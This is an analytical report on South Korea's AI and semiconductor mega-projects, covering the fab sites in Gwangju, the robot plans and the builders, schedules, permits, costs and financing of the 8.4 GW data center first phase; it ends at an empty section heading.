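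US forces also use about 1.7 square kilometers of the base, alone or jointly, so Washington has to agree to return that land. The land then needs a soil survey and probably a clean-up. Clean-up took at least four to five years at former US bases north of Seoul. If it took as long in Gwangju after a handover in 2028, the land would not be ready until 2032 or later.

The government therefore wants to start with about 2.1 square kilometers, including an ammunition depot that it can free up earlier. This first part is scheduled to have power and water by the end of 2028 and two finished fabs by the end of 2029, and to begin mass production in June 2030 (박, 2026, *김정관 "호남 반도체 클러스터 팹 배치, 이달 안에 마무리 예정*). President Lee's five-year term ends that month, and Kang had said in June that the government wanted the fabs finished within his term.

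Kang cited as a model the fab that the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC built in about two years in Kumamoto, Japan. The deputy land minister told lawmakers in November that the government might formally designate the Gwangju site in the second half of 2027. That would leave a little over two years for the fabs, about as long as Kumamoto took, if the utilities are ready on time. Builders could gain some time by starting on parts of the site before the designation, which the government is looking into.

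The fabs also need large amounts of water because they repeatedly rinse wafers with ultrapure water, from which filters have removed nearly every mineral and particle. All four would need up to 650,000 tonnes of water a day, enough to fill about 260 Olympic swimming pools, as well as 6.3 GW of power.

At the June briefing, Yoon Seok-dae, head of the state water company K-water, said that existing dams in the region could supply 400,000 to 500,000 tonnes, presumably per day, after some adjustments. He expected at least another 300,000 from dams that belong to local governments, serve farms or generate electricity. The first amount should be enough for two of the four fabs, if all four need about the same amount. To supply all four, K-water would need some of the water that farmers, towns and power stations now control, which would be harder to negotiate in a dry year.

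By mid-November the southwestern project was still only a plan. The city had hoped to sign an agreement with SK Hynix in October for the company's place on the site, but on 10 November the government was still waiting for the companies to decide where each fab would go. Industry Minister Kim Jung-kwan expected them to decide by the end of the month. He told lawmakers that no company wanted to withdraw and that all of them wanted to move faster.

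SK Hynix held nine meetings with the city between July and September and asked for as much land as possible, while Samsung pressed for an earlier start, according to *SK는 부지·삼성은 속도 각기 다른 전략… 호남 반도체 투자 구체화* (이, 2026). SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, inspected the site on 9 October. But an industry official said at about the same time that companies could not set the timing and size of their investment until the power and water plans were firm.

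### Whether politics chose the southwest

The presidential office and the companies deny that the government pushed the chip plants into the southwest, President Lee's political heartland. Kang attributed the investment to rising demand for AI chips and warned that Korea would lose business to rivals such as the US memory maker Micron if it did not expand. A business source told Financial News that companies would not risk so much money just because the government pressured them.

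Those arguments explain why the companies need more fabs, and the shortage of power and water around Seoul explains why they would look elsewhere, but neither explains why both picked the same region in the same month. On 10 June, Samsung was studying only a packaging plant for Gwangju, as the government pressed for more investment outside the capital, according to *Samsung mulls new chip packaging plant in Gwangju* (Nam, 2026). Less than three weeks later, it pledged 400 trillion won for two fabs there and put its packaging in Chungcheong instead. SK Hynix was still comparing a site in South Jeolla with locations abroad three days before the briefing, according to *Samsung eyes Gwangju chip site* (Wang, 2026).

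Kang said the companies considered the airport the best site, but they were choosing from a shortlist of places in the southwest. Samsung said it was interested in Gwangju partly because it expected government support for power, water, workers and living conditions. Most likely, the companies wanted more capacity and the government made the southwest much more attractive than it would otherwise have been. President Lee had described his role in almost those terms.

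The cost of the promised support matters more to taxpayers than who suggested Gwangju. Lee Jong-wook, a lawmaker for the conservative People Power Party, complained in November that the government had not disclosed enough of the project's budget and was rushing the project. In August, the government had sought to exempt the site's power and water projects from the preliminary feasibility studies that large public works normally need. An exemption saves time but removes an independent check on whether the works are worth their cost.

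### Humanoid robots and physical AI

Robots have their own mega-project but receive very little of the money. South Korea had about 1% of the world market for humanoid robots in 2025, and the government wants to raise this to 20%, according to The Next Web's *South Korea bets $880bn to win the AI era* (2026). The government has not set a target year for this. It wants humanoids for ten major industries on the market in 2028 and plans to train 10,000 robotics specialists over five years.

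The government would create some early demand by buying humanoids for schools, defense and disaster response. It also plans to put more than 1,000 industry-specific robots into use each year. These orders would give Korean makers their first customers and data from real workplaces, which they need to train the AI that controls the robots. But the orders would hardly be enough to support mass production, which Industry Minister Kim said China had already begun.

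Hyundai Motor Group plans a robot factory and a parts complex at Saemangeum, reclaimed land on the west coast. It would also help its car-parts suppliers switch to making robot components. A humanoid robot needs motors, gears, sensors and batteries, and car suppliers already make related parts in large numbers. Samsung plans to develop humanoids at Gumi, in the southeast.

Neither the government nor the companies have published a total for robots. Samsung's 60 trillion won for the whole southeast is a little over 2% of its pledge, and that money also has to cover industries other than robots. Even if all of the unexplained 127 trillion won in the government's total went to robots, they would receive only about 8% of that total.

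## The 8.4 gigawatts by builder, site and date

The data center plan is easier to check than the robot plan because it has a target in gigawatts, named builders and a deadline. SK Group is to build 5 GW of the first phase, GS Group 2.4 GW and Naver 1 GW. In *Pouring 1,000 trillion into the 'heart of AI'*, Han (2026) also breaks down SK's share by region. Ulsan, an industrial port in the southeast, would get 1 GW, and Daegu and the surrounding province of North Gyeongsang 2 GW. The center of the country and the southwest would get 1 GW each.

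These three companies account for all 8.4 GW, so smaller projects by other companies would add to that total. Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, began building a 60-megawatt data center at Gumi in early November, according to *Samsung SDS breaks ground on AI data center in Gumi* (Nam, 2026). (A megawatt, or MW, is a thousandth of a gigawatt.) A consortium that includes Samsung SDS also plans to build a National AI Computing Center with 15,000 AI chips at Haenam, in the far southwest, by 2028, according to *Future Survival at Stake… GS Holdings Joins Naver in All-Out Effort* (Han, 2026).

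| Builder and site | Capacity | Status in early December 2026 | First power | Full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK, Ulsan (first buildings) | 0.1 GW | Under construction | About 40 MW in November 2027 | February 2029 |
| SK, Ulsan (expansion) | 0.9 GW | Planned; needs more land | 2029 or later | No date given |
| SK, Daegu and North Gyeongsang | 2 GW | Region only | 2029 or later | No date given |
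| SK, central region | 1 GW | Region only | 2029 or later | No date given |
| SK, southwest | 1 GW | Region only | 2029 or later | No date given |
| GS, Donghae (first half) | 1.2 GW | Under construction | 100 MW in the second quarter of 2028 | 2029 |
| GS, Donghae (second half) | 1.2 GW | Planned | No date given | 2029 in the July plan; no date given in November |
| Naver, Sejong | 0.2 GW | Expansion of an existing data center proposed | 55 MW in the first half of 2027 | 2028 |
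| Naver, Sejong and possibly elsewhere | 0.8 GW | Long-term aim | No date given | No date given |

### SK's five gigawatts

SK Telecom is building the Ulsan data center with Amazon Web Services. The first buildings will have a capacity of 103 MW and hold about 60,000 GPUs. About 40 MW should be running by November 2027 and the rest by February 2029, according to Asia Economy's *SK and AWS to Build Multi-Trillion-Won Data Center in Ulsan*. SK needs more land next to the site to add the 900 MW that would bring the data center to 1 GW, according to Asia Economy's *Ulsan, the 'Home of SK'...Laying the Groundwork for a Quantum Leap*.

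Some reports put Ulsan much further along than the detailed schedule, which has only roughly the first 40 MW running by 2027, about 4% of the planned gigawatt. BTW Media reports that a 1 GW facility will enter service there that year, while *1,000 Trillion Won and 3 Million GPUs* (Yun, 2026) gives a figure of 100 MW due online in 2027.

The other 4 GW have a region but no named site. SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said in June that the first 5 GW would go to regions where the group had already secured power and land, Han reported. SK Telecom was more cautious in its announcement, listing site selection, power supply and "key anchor tenants" as things it still had to consider. An anchor tenant is a large customer that commits to renting much of a data center, often before it is built, and lenders usually want a project to have one. SK Telecom's board has approved the plan, but BTW Media reported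 that the company was still reviewing the schedule.

Even the regional split is unsettled. Han's figures add up to 3 GW for the southeast (Ulsan, Daegu and North Gyeongsang), while SK Telecom gives "over 2GW". At a briefing in the southeastern city of Jinju on 3 July, SK Telecom's chief executive, Jung Jai-hun, put the investment in the region at 140 trillion won, which would pay for 2 GW at SK's own estimate of 70 trillion won per gigawatt. Up to 1 GW of the first phase may therefore not have a region yet.

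### The Donghae campus

GS chose Donghae, a port on the east coast, largely because nearby power plants have spare capacity. The campus would be the largest part of the first phase, and its timetable changed between July and November.

On 8 July, GS signed an agreement with the city and the province of Gangwon. At the time, it planned to open 1.2 GW in 2028 and another 1.2 GW in 2029, according to w.media's *Gangwon and GS sign agreement for 2.4 GW AI data center campus* (2026). When GS broke ground on 28 November, it planned to finish 100 MW in the second quarter of 2028 and the rest of the first 1.2 GW in stages through 2029, according to 장's *GS, 30조원 AI 인프라 사업 본궤도⋯허태수 "글로벌 허브 도약 출발점"* (2026), which gives no date for the second 1.2 GW.

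In five months, the full opening of the first half moved back by a year, and the second half no longer has a date. GS had planned to have 2.4 GW running by the end of 2029 but now has a timetable for only 1.2 GW. Even if SK and Naver finished everything on time, the national total would reach 7.2 GW instead of 8.4 GW. GS could still make up the difference by building both halves at once, but it would have to start the second half soon because the first is to take up to three years.

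Land may be one reason for the change. The July agreement covered about 231,000 square meters in an industrial park. The November plan uses about 264,000 square meters there for 700 MW and places the other 500 MW of the first half on additional land. At the same density, the 1.7 GW outside the original site would need about another 640,000 square meters.

GS has its building permit and has passed the assessment of the campus's effect on the power grid. An underground cable will connect the site to the Bukpyeong substation. GS changed the cable's route to avoid the area of the town's traditional market after hearing from residents. The company has also signed memoranda with the electrical equipment maker LS Electric, the steelmaker Posco, the phone operator LG Uplus and Honeywell Technologies.

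GS had not named a power supplier or any tenants when it broke ground (Voltgrid News, *GS Breaks Ground on 1.2 GW Donghae AI Data Center*, 2026). It can put up the buildings without tenants, but filling them with chips would be risky because chips lose value quickly as new generations come out. GS could therefore meet its 2029 date with finished halls that contain few computers. President Lee said at the ceremony that the campus would help attract early investment from global companies (The Korea Times), so he evidently expects some customers to come later.

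The construction schedule is very fast by Korean standards. Ulsan's builders planned to break ground in August 2025, leaving about 27 months to the first 40 MW and 42 months to the full 103 MW. Samsung SDS has allowed about 26 months for its 60 MW at Gumi. GS wants its first 100 MW in 16 to 19 months and 1,200 MW within 37 months.

American builders have planned to go even faster. The developer Crusoe began work on a 1.2 GW site for the Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, in June 2024 and planned to have all of it powered by mid-2026. The Donghae construction schedule is therefore not implausible, although no Korean company has yet built a data center of that size. GS has its own construction company, which will probably help.

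GS will also have to compete for electricians and equipment. *South Korea data center market to hit KRW11T by 2029* (Chiang, 2026) reports that a researcher at the Korea Data Center Council, an industry body, expected the country's data center completions to peak in 2028. That forecast dates from early June, before the government announced the 8.4 GW target.

### Naver's gigawatt

Naver's 1 GW is the smallest share, and most of it is a long-term aim. The company plans to install 55 MW of Nvidia equipment at its Sejong data center in the first half of 2027 and to reach 200 MW by 2028. In its July release, Nvidia wrote that Naver "intends" to expand to 1 GW but gave no date. Naver still has to arrange part of the financing for the 200 MW.

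The government nevertheless counts the full gigawatt toward a 2029 target. Some of that capacity may be outside Sejong, since Han gives the location as "Sejong + α", Korean shorthand for "Sejong and more". If Naver completes only the 200 MW by the end of 2029, the first phase loses another 0.8 GW.

### Whether 2029 is a finishing date

Bae, the science minister, said builders would complete the first phase by 2029. SK Telecom, however, announced that it would open its 5 GW "in stages starting in 2029". Yun (2026), in *Global AIDC Competition*, wrote on 30 June that SK would build 5 GW by 2029, but five days later, after Jung's presentation in Jinju, wrote of phased openings from 2029. The company's wording is the better guide because SK has to build the sites.

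Only three projects are scheduled to be fully operational by the end of 2029: the first buildings at Ulsan, the first half of Donghae and the 200 MW at Sejong. Together they come to about 1.5 GW, or 18% of the target. Anything else SK opens in 2029 would add to that total. To reach 8.4 GW, SK would have to open all its remaining sites in the first year of its staged opening, GS would have to finish the second half of Donghae, and Naver would have to build a gigawatt for which it has given no date.

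Reuters reported that the government aims to start construction by the first half of 2028, a schedule that also makes completion in 2029 unlikely. A builder who broke ground in January 2028 and kept to the Donghae schedule would have the first 100 MW in mid-2029 and the full 1.2 GW between early 2030 and early 2031. Starting in June would delay the first 100 MW to the end of 2029 or slightly later.

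The government's dates are more consistent if "by 2029" means that every site is at least under construction and some are running. The presidential office's English account is compatible with this reading, because Theresia gives the first phase's capacity but no completion date. On present schedules, the more realistic figure for the end of 2029 is 1.5 GW plus whatever SK can open in its first year. If SK opened a full gigawatt that year, the total would be about 2.5 GW, less than a third of the target.

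### What a gigawatt counts

The size of a data center can mean the power available to its computers or the power the whole site draws, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The industry often uses the smaller figure, the power for the computers. For example, Asia Economy gives an "IT load" of 46 MW, which covers only the computing equipment, for a Seoul data center owned by SK Broadband, a subsidiary of SK Telecom.

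SK's 5 GW may also exclude cooling. Yun reports SK's estimate that the first 5 GW will use 50 TWh a year, an average of 5.7 GW, but a site with a maximum draw of 5 GW could use at most 43.8 TWh. If the computers alone draw 5 GW constantly, cooling and other equipment would add 14%, which is plausible for a modern site with liquid cooling. The estimate could also be rough, since no data center runs at its maximum all year.

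The government's power promise suggests instead that the target covers whole sites. In June, Kim Sung-whan, the climate and energy minister, promised the data centers "at least 8 GW" of electricity, which is close to 8.4 GW. If the target covers only the computers, an extra 14% for the rest of the sites would bring the maximum to about 9.6 GW, 1.6 GW above the promised minimum. Neither the government nor the builders have settled which the target covers. The difference matters for the grid because it is larger than the first half of Donghae.

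SK's chip numbers are uncertain too. It plans 3 million GPUs for 5 GW, or about 1.7 kilowatts each. The ratio is nearly the same at Ulsan, with 60,000 GPUs for 103 MW, so SK may have scaled up that site's design. The San Francisco figures came to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. At that rate, 5 GW would power only 2 million GPUs.

### How much larger than today's data centers

In 2024, South Korea had 161 data centers with a total of 2.5 GW of contracted power, according to Asia Economy. Contracted power is the maximum that KEPCO, the state-controlled electricity company, has agreed to supply to a customer, so it covers the whole site. The first phase's 8.4 GW would be more than three times the 2024 total, and the difference is even larger if the 8.4 GW covers only the computers.

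The target requires a larger increase in pace than in capacity. Contracted power grew from 1.6 GW in 2020 to 2.5 GW in 2024, an average of just over 0.2 GW a year. Completing 8.4 GW between mid-2026 and the end of 2029 would take about 2.4 GW a year, more than ten times that rate. Even the 1.5 GW with firm dates would require about twice the 2020–2024 rate.

Earlier large plans for Korean data centers have produced little. A 2023 survey by the industry ministry found demand for 723 new data centers with 49 GW of capacity by 2029, almost twenty times the contracted power of all the country's data centers in 2024. Developers can request electricity at several sites before they have a customer or funding for any of them, so such surveys tend to measure interest rather than firm plans. The first phase is more concrete because it has named builders, but most of SK's share has neither a site nor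 a known tenant.

SK is building for future demand, much of it from foreign technology companies. The new capacity is not meant to relieve a current shortage. Kang Joong-hyup, who chairs the Korea Data Center Association, told Yun that there were "almost no cases" of companies being unable to offer a service for lack of data center space. SK can slow down if the expected customers do not come, which is another reason to treat its 5 GW as a maximum for the first phase.

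### Permits and the special law

The builders will get a new permit system in March 2027, under a special act to promote AI data centers. The National Assembly passed the act on 7 May 2026, almost two months before the mega-projects, combining six bills from the government and opposition sides. The law firm Shin & Kim expected it to take effect in February 2027, but the nine-month waiting period began only when the government promulgated the act on 9 June, the date given in Asia Economy's *Government to Prepare Subordinate Statutes for AI Data Center Special Act*.

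Under the act, a builder submits one application to the science ministry instead of dealing separately with each agency. If an agency does not refuse its part within a fixed period, the law treats that part as approved the day after the period ends. The period is 150 days for the power system impact assessment, which examines whether the grid can supply a large new user, and 90 days for consultations on energy use. The act also relaxes rules on parking spaces, elevators and artworks, which make little sense for buildings that mostly hold servers.

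Since June 2024, new data centers of 10 MW or more have had to pass the impact assessment, and by early 2025 none had. Shin & Kim describe an exemption for AI data centers outside the Seoul region, but it seems to be narrower. Asia Economy's *AIDC Special Act Passes National Assembly... Introduction of Approval Timeout System (Comprehensive)* reports that it covers new or expanded AI data centers below a certain size and existing data centers converted to AI. If so, a gigawatt-scale campus would probably still need the assessment, though with a deadline for the answer.

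Gangwon got the Donghae project approved under the old system in less time than the new deadline would allow for the assessment alone. The project broke ground 143 days after the July agreement, and the approvals in that time included the grid assessment, a building permit and a change to the industrial park's management plan. *전국 첫 기가와트급 '동해 GS AI데이터센터' 착공* (배, 2026) attributes the speed to support from the city and the province, whose governor, Woo Sang-ho, devoted his first order in office to a data center task force. SK will need similar support from several local governments at once, so the new law could be more useful to SK than it would have been to GS.

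An exemption or an automatic approval lets a company build without proving that the grid can serve the site, but the site still needs a connection from KEPCO. Industry officials told Asia Economy that power supply and local acceptance remained bottlenecks. Lawmakers removed a provision that would have let data centers outside the Seoul region buy electricity directly from gas-fired plants. The final act allows such purchases only from renewable generators. Shin & Kim attribute the change to concern that direct links to gas plants could make the national grid harder to run.

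Environmental groups and some politicians object that the act promotes data centers without requiring them to use renewable energy, and that future generations will be left with the safety and environmental problems (Bizhankook). Their criticism of automatic approval has some merit, because although the deadline stops officials from delaying a project by doing nothing, it also lets a project go ahead because an agency was too busy to examine it.

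The act's effect depends largely on the detailed rules, including the size limit for the exemption. The science ministry had finished the public notice period for its draft decree by late November. The act also provides for special AI data center zones. The government hopes to designate them in the first quarter of 2027, and Woo wants Gangwon to be one.

### The Alliance and Korean AI chips

Two new bodies are supposed to help the builders. The first is a task force of ministries that met on 14 July and plans to meet monthly. Kim (2026), in *Government Task Force Launched to Support AI Data Center Mega-Projects*, says it deals with sites, power, water and finance. The second is the AI Data Center Alliance, which the government launched two weeks later and which includes the companies. Money Today describes it as a consultative body, so it can recommend changes but not issue permits or connect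 sites to the grid.

The science ministry and Jung Jai-hun of SK Telecom co-chair the Alliance. Its twelve participating companies include all three builders or their subsidiaries. Naver Cloud leads a group for data center operators, LG Electronics leads one for equipment suppliers, and the internet company Kakao leads one for regulation and training. A separate team is to work out how Korean companies could sell complete data centers abroad, for example to the United Arab Emirates. Han (2026) reported in *Let’s Seize the 3- to 5-Year 'Golden Window'* that the groups were due to draw up roadmaps in the third quarter of 2026.

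The Alliance serves two aims that can conflict. The builders want to open data centers quickly, with equipment that their customers trust. Suppliers such as LG Electronics, LS Electric and the chip designer FuriosaAI want the builders to buy Korean products, partly because foreign buyers will ask where the equipment is already in use. The operators' group is supposed to help both sides by testing Korean equipment at large scale before builders install it in commercial sites. The science ministry also plans a 2027 competition to choose the location of a data center cluster with a large test site.

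The government also wants the data centers to give priority to Korean AI chips. Han names four makers: FuriosaAI, Rebellions, DeepX and Mobilint. They design neural processing units (NPUs), which are specialized for the calculations in AI models and less flexible than GPUs. This specialization can make them cheaper to run for inference, which repeats similar calculations many times.

The capacity planned so far has little room for Korean NPUs. SK has described its first 5 GW in terms of 3 million GPUs, and Naver is building its 200 MW on Nvidia's platform. Customers usually choose the chips, and SK hopes to attract large foreign technology companies, which have software written for Nvidia's GPUs or their own chips. The government could require Korean chips in data centers it pays for, but requiring them at commercial sites would make those sites less attractive. Korean NPUs are more likely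 to get their first large orders from public projects and test sites than from the first phase.

### The second phase

SK accounts for all 10 GW planned for 2030 to 2035. Its 15 GW across both phases, GS's 2.4 GW and Naver's 1 GW add up to the government's total of 18.4 GW. GS also wants to build data centers outside Donghae, according to 장, but the total includes no capacity for them.

The national target for 2035 therefore depends on one company, SK, which describes its own plan as "up to" 15 GW. If SK finishes its first 5 GW by the end of 2029, it will have to open an average of 1.7 GW a year over the following six years to reach 15 GW. If it has opened only 1 GW by then, it will have to average more than 2.3 GW a year, about as much as GS plans for the whole of Donghae.

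## What the data centers cost and who would pay

About four-fifths of the 550 trillion won planned for the first phase would buy computers. The rest would pay for the buildings, power equipment and cooling. Some published costs leave out the computers, which makes similar projects appear to differ fivefold in price. The distinction also affects who pays, because a builder can put up the data halls and leave a tenant to buy the computers.

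### The cost of one gigawatt

The government's figure of 550 trillion won for 8.4 GW comes to about 65 trillion won per gigawatt. The companies' figures range from 12.5 trillion to 93 trillion won per gigawatt.

| Estimate | Total | Capacity | Trillion won per GW | Computers included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, first phase | 550 trillion won | 8.4 GW | 65 | Almost certainly |
| SK Telecom, July | 70 trillion won | 1 GW | 70 | Yes |
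| SK Hyper, October | $350 billion (463 trillion won) | 5 GW | 93 | Yes |
| SK and AWS, first Ulsan buildings | 7 trillion won | 0.103 GW | 68 | Probably |
| Naver, Sejong | About $10 billion (14.5 trillion won) | 0.2 GW | 72 | Yes |
| GS, whole project | Up to 120 trillion won | 2.4 GW | 50 | Yes |
| GS, facilities only | 30 trillion won | 2.4 GW | 12.5 | No |

In early July, GS initially planned to invest 30 trillion won directly in a project worth 120 trillion overall, according to *GS건설, 데이터센터가 새 성장축···'동해 프로젝트' 수혜 기대* (박, 2026). 장 explains that the 30 trillion pays for the facilities, while GPUs, memory and other equipment could bring the total to 120 trillion. Comparing only the 30 trillion, which excludes this equipment, with SK's estimate would make GS's price look like less than a fifth of SK's.

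The government seems to have used the larger GS figure in its 550 trillion won total. At 70 trillion won per gigawatt, SK's 5 GW would cost 350 trillion, and GS's project adds 120 trillion. That leaves 80 trillion for Naver's gigawatt, fairly close to the 72 trillion implied by its Sejong expansion.

Even with computers included, GS's cost per gigawatt is well below SK's. Part of the gap may come from how GS measures capacity. Voltgrid News reported that GS's data center subsidiary does not specify whether the 2.4 GW is the power drawn from the grid or the power available to the computers. If it is the power drawn from the grid, and cooling and other equipment add 14% to what the computers use, the cost rises to 57 trillion won per gigawatt of computing. GS also has no signed tenant, so it can only guess which chips the data centers will hold.

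The 7 trillion won cost given for Ulsan almost certainly covers only the first 103 MW. The Korea Times' *SK chairman calls for sustainable AI biz model amid investment boom* (2026) gives that cost alongside a capacity of nearly 900 MW, which would make Ulsan cheaper per gigawatt than GS's empty halls.

SK's latest estimate is the hardest to explain. SK Telecom set up a subsidiary, SK Hyper, in July to develop its large data centers. In October, SK Hyper's chief executive, Jung Suk-keun, estimated that the first 5 GW would cost $350 billion, including equipment, according to 财闻's *SK电信旗下公司寻求3500亿美元融资建设AI数据中心* (2026). SK Telecom's July estimate for the same 5 GW was 350 trillion won. Either the cost rose by a third in less than four months or someone confused the currencies. A real increase is possible, since SK Telecom had already blamed rising memory prices for part of the cost.

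The estimates also depend on the exchange rate, because Nvidia sells its processors in dollars. At $50 billion, a gigawatt cost about 77 trillion won in late June but 67 trillion in late November, after the won strengthened.

### What the money buys

A typical gigawatt at the government's average of 65 trillion won would divide roughly as follows, using GS's figure for the facilities:

- **Land and buildings:** about 4 trillion won.
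- **Power and cooling equipment:** about 8.5 trillion won, for transformers, switchgear, batteries, generators, pumps and chillers.
- **Computing equipment:** about 52.5 trillion won, for processors, memory, servers and network links.

GS has not said how much of its 12.5 trillion won per gigawatt is for buildings and how much is for equipment. The share used here for power and cooling, about two-thirds, is an assumption based on these systems usually costing more than the building around them.

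According to NVIDIA, Naver's 200 MW would hold roughly 100,000 GPUs, or 500,000 per gigawatt. A computing cost of 52.5 trillion won per gigawatt therefore comes to about 105 million won per GPU, including its share of the servers and network.

The facilities for the whole first phase would cost about 105 trillion won, and the computing equipment about 445 trillion. If tenants brought their own chips, the Korean builders could build the promised 8.4 GW of data centers while spending only about a fifth of the announced sum themselves.

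### What a gigawatt must earn

Chips lose value so quickly that an owner has to recover their cost within a few years. The following example assumes that one company owns everything in a 65-trillion-won, one-gigawatt data center and borrows the full cost at 7% interest.

| Cost | Assumption | Trillion won a year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 52.5 trillion won, repaid over 5 years | 12.8 |
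| Buildings, power and cooling | 12.5 trillion won, repaid over 20 years | 1.2 |
| Electricity | 7 TWh at 170 won per kilowatt-hour | 1.2 |
| Staff, repairs and insurance | 2% of the building and equipment cost | 1.3 |
| **Total** | | **16.5** |

As with a mortgage, the repayments are equal yearly sums that cover both the loan and the interest. The electricity figure is based on a load factor of 80%.

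The gigawatt would have to bring in about 16.5 trillion won ($12.3 billion) a year to break even. That is nearly as much as SK Telecom's total revenue, which was running at about 17.4 trillion won a year in the second quarter. If customers rented the GPUs 80% of the time, they would have to pay about 4,700 won ($3.50) per GPU per hour. All 8.4 GW would have to bring in about 138 trillion won a year, or 5% of South Korea's GDP.

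The yearly cost depends most on how long the chips last. It would rise to 19.2 trillion won if the equipment lasted only four years and fall to 13.4 trillion if it lasted seven. Borrowing at 10% instead of 7% would add 1.3 trillion. Doubling the price of electricity would add 1.2 trillion, less than half the effect of losing one year of chip life.

Two American contracts offer a rough comparison. Anthropic agreed to pay $35 billion for 700 MW in Texas and $45 billion for 460 MW in West Virginia, according to *앤트로픽, 美 데이터센터 47조원 계약…700㎿ 확보* (정, 2026). 정 does not give the length of either contract. If they ran for five years, the Texas contract would bring in about $10 billion per gigawatt a year and the West Virginia contract about $20 billion, compared with $12.3 billion in the example. If they ran for ten years, both would fall short of that figure.

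GS would need much less income if it owned only the facilities and a tenant supplied the chips and paid for electricity. Rent of about 1.4 trillion won a year per gigawatt would cover its loan and upkeep. But GS would need that rent for 20 years, and a tenant whose chips last five years may not want to sign a lease that long.

### SK's plan to build with other people's money

SK Telecom cannot pay for 5 GW of data centers out of its own earnings. It made an operating profit of 566 billion won in the second quarter of 2026, and at that rate the company would need about 155 years to earn 350 trillion won.

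The company's board has instead approved 750 billion won for SK Hyper through 2030, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom establishes AI data centre unit for planned 15 GW build-out*. SK Hyper is to use the money to secure land, build substations and find customers. SK Telecom's finance chief, Park Jong-seok, said on the August results call that the company would invest 330 billion won of this in 2026 and could comfortably afford it. The 750 billion won is about 0.2% of what 5 GW would cost.

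Park also said the company's first principle was to secure customers before building (안 (2026), in *SKT의 AIDC 원칙 '고객 확보 후 구축'⋯"외부자금도 활용" [컨콜 종합]*). Financial investors would then provide most of the construction money. SK Telecom promised to limit its own spending to what its finances and a stable dividend allow, and to expand to 5 GW only as real demand appears. This is prudent, but it means the largest block of capacity in the government's plan depends on customers SK has yet to sign.

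In July the company named four sources of money: its own investment, partners, long-term customer contracts and project finance. Project finance is a loan that the lender expects to be repaid from one project's income, not by the parent company. In practice, the last three sources depend on finding an anchor tenant.

SK Hyper is in talks with large technology companies and financial investors, and hopes to finish its first outside fundraising by early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SK Hyper Seeks Outside Funding for Five-Gigawatt Data Center Phase* (2026). It would raise the rest over the following three to four years, so the last of the money would arrive in 2030 or early 2031, after the government's 2029 date for the first phase.

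The largest outside investment so far is in SK Horizon, a company in a different part of the group. SK Telecom said in August that it would create SK Horizon by splitting off the data center business of its subsidiary SK Broadband. The American investment firm KKR and a Korean consortium led by IMM Investment agreed to invest 3.08 trillion won for a combined 49% (유, 2026, *네이버 이어 SKT에 '조 단위 베팅'···AI 데이터센터로 몰리는 큰손들*). SK Telecom keeps the other 51%. SK Horizon will have eight existing data centers and new ones at Ulsan and in the Guro district of Seoul, 318 MW in all.

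At that price, SK Horizon is worth about 6.3 trillion won, or 20 trillion per gigawatt, while GS expects to build facilities for 12.5 trillion per gigawatt. The comparison is loose because a company's value also depends on its debts and profits, but investors were evidently willing to pay well for a business with data centers already operating. SK Hyper has to raise over a hundred times as much for sites that mostly do not exist yet.

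### Naver's $10 billion and GS's 15 trillion won

Naver has named two investors, but neither has to pay yet. Brookfield's offer of up to $9 billion is nonbinding. Nvidia says it plans to invest $1 billion in Naver itself, but only if Naver first secures at least $9 billion in committed financing from elsewhere. If Brookfield withdrew and Naver could not replace its money, Naver would lose Nvidia's investment too.

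Naver would pay whatever the two investors do not cover, so the project could cost more than $10 billion. That is more than Naver's 2025 sales of $8.2 billion. The investment would also be large for Brookfield, which now manages about $12 billion of assets in Korea.

Nvidia would get much of its investment back as revenue, because Naver plans to fill the 200 MW with Nvidia equipment. The investment helps Naver start sooner, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a customer agreeing to rent capacity would be.

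GS has to pay for 15 trillion won of facilities in the first half of the Donghae project, and it named no financing partner when it broke ground. It is considering joint ventures in which technology companies would own and run the data center with it, according to 界面's *Anthropic据悉洽谈租赁韩国GS集团的AI数据中心* (2026). A partner that also rents the space would pay part of the construction cost and make it easier for GS to borrow the rest.

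### Public funds and the holding-company rules

The state could lend some of the money through the National Growth Fund, which the government set up in December 2025 to channel 150 trillion won over five years into AI, chips and other advanced industries. About half of the fund is state-backed, and the rest comes from private finance. The entire fund would cover only 27% of the first phase's cost, and chipmakers, battery makers and drug companies also want a share.

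Cheap public loans would also reduce costs less than their size suggests. In the one-gigawatt example, lending for the facilities at 4% instead of 7% would save about 0.3 trillion won a year out of 16.5 trillion. Extending the same rate to the chips would save another trillion won a year, but the fund would be lending against equipment that loses most of its value within five years.

The government's "Future Response Fund", which would draw on chip tax revenue, is still a proposal. Connor reported, without giving an amount, that it would support the three mega-projects as well as housing, start-ups and job support for people in their twenties and thirties. The data centers would have to compete with those programs for money. Because the fund relies on chip taxes, it would have the least to spend in a slump, when private investors would also be hardest to find.

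Ownership rules limit how SK can bring in partners. SK Hyper is a subsidiary of SK Telecom, which is itself a subsidiary of SK's holding company. Korean law normally requires a company at that level to own 100% of any company below it, so SK Hyper cannot easily set up a company for one campus and sell part of it to an investor.

In December 2025 the government proposed lowering the ownership requirement to 50% for advanced industries, mainly to help SK Hynix finance fabs. If the change also covers data centers, an investor could own up to half of a single campus, and SK Hyper would need to raise much less money for each one. SK can already sell shares one level above the individual campuses, as it is doing with SK Horizon.

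### How much of the money is committed

| Money | Amount | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom's investment in SK Hyper | 0.75 trillion won by 2030 | Approved by the board |
| First Ulsan buildings, SK and AWS | 7 trillion won | Under construction |
| KKR and the IMM consortium in SK Horizon | 3.08 trillion won | Agreed; partly for existing data centers |
| First half of Donghae, GS | 15 trillion won | Construction begun; no financing partner named |
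| Brookfield for Naver | Up to $9 billion (12 trillion won) | Nonbinding |
| Nvidia for Naver | $1 billion (1.3 trillion won) | Depends on $9 billion of other financing |
| SK Hyper's first 5 GW | $350 billion | In talks with investors and tenants |
| Future Response Fund | No amount given | Proposed |

On a generous count, firm commitments total about 23 trillion won, or 4% of the 550 trillion. That count includes SK Hyper's 0.75 trillion, the 7 trillion for Ulsan and GS's 15 trillion. It excludes the SK Horizon investment because that company is taking over the Ulsan site, so adding it would count part of Ulsan twice.

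GS's 15 trillion won is the weakest item in that count. Work has begun on a 100 MW portion, and its share of the facility costs would be about 1.25 trillion won. Counting only that amount reduces the total to 9 trillion won, less than 2% of the planned investment.

### The San Francisco data center agreements

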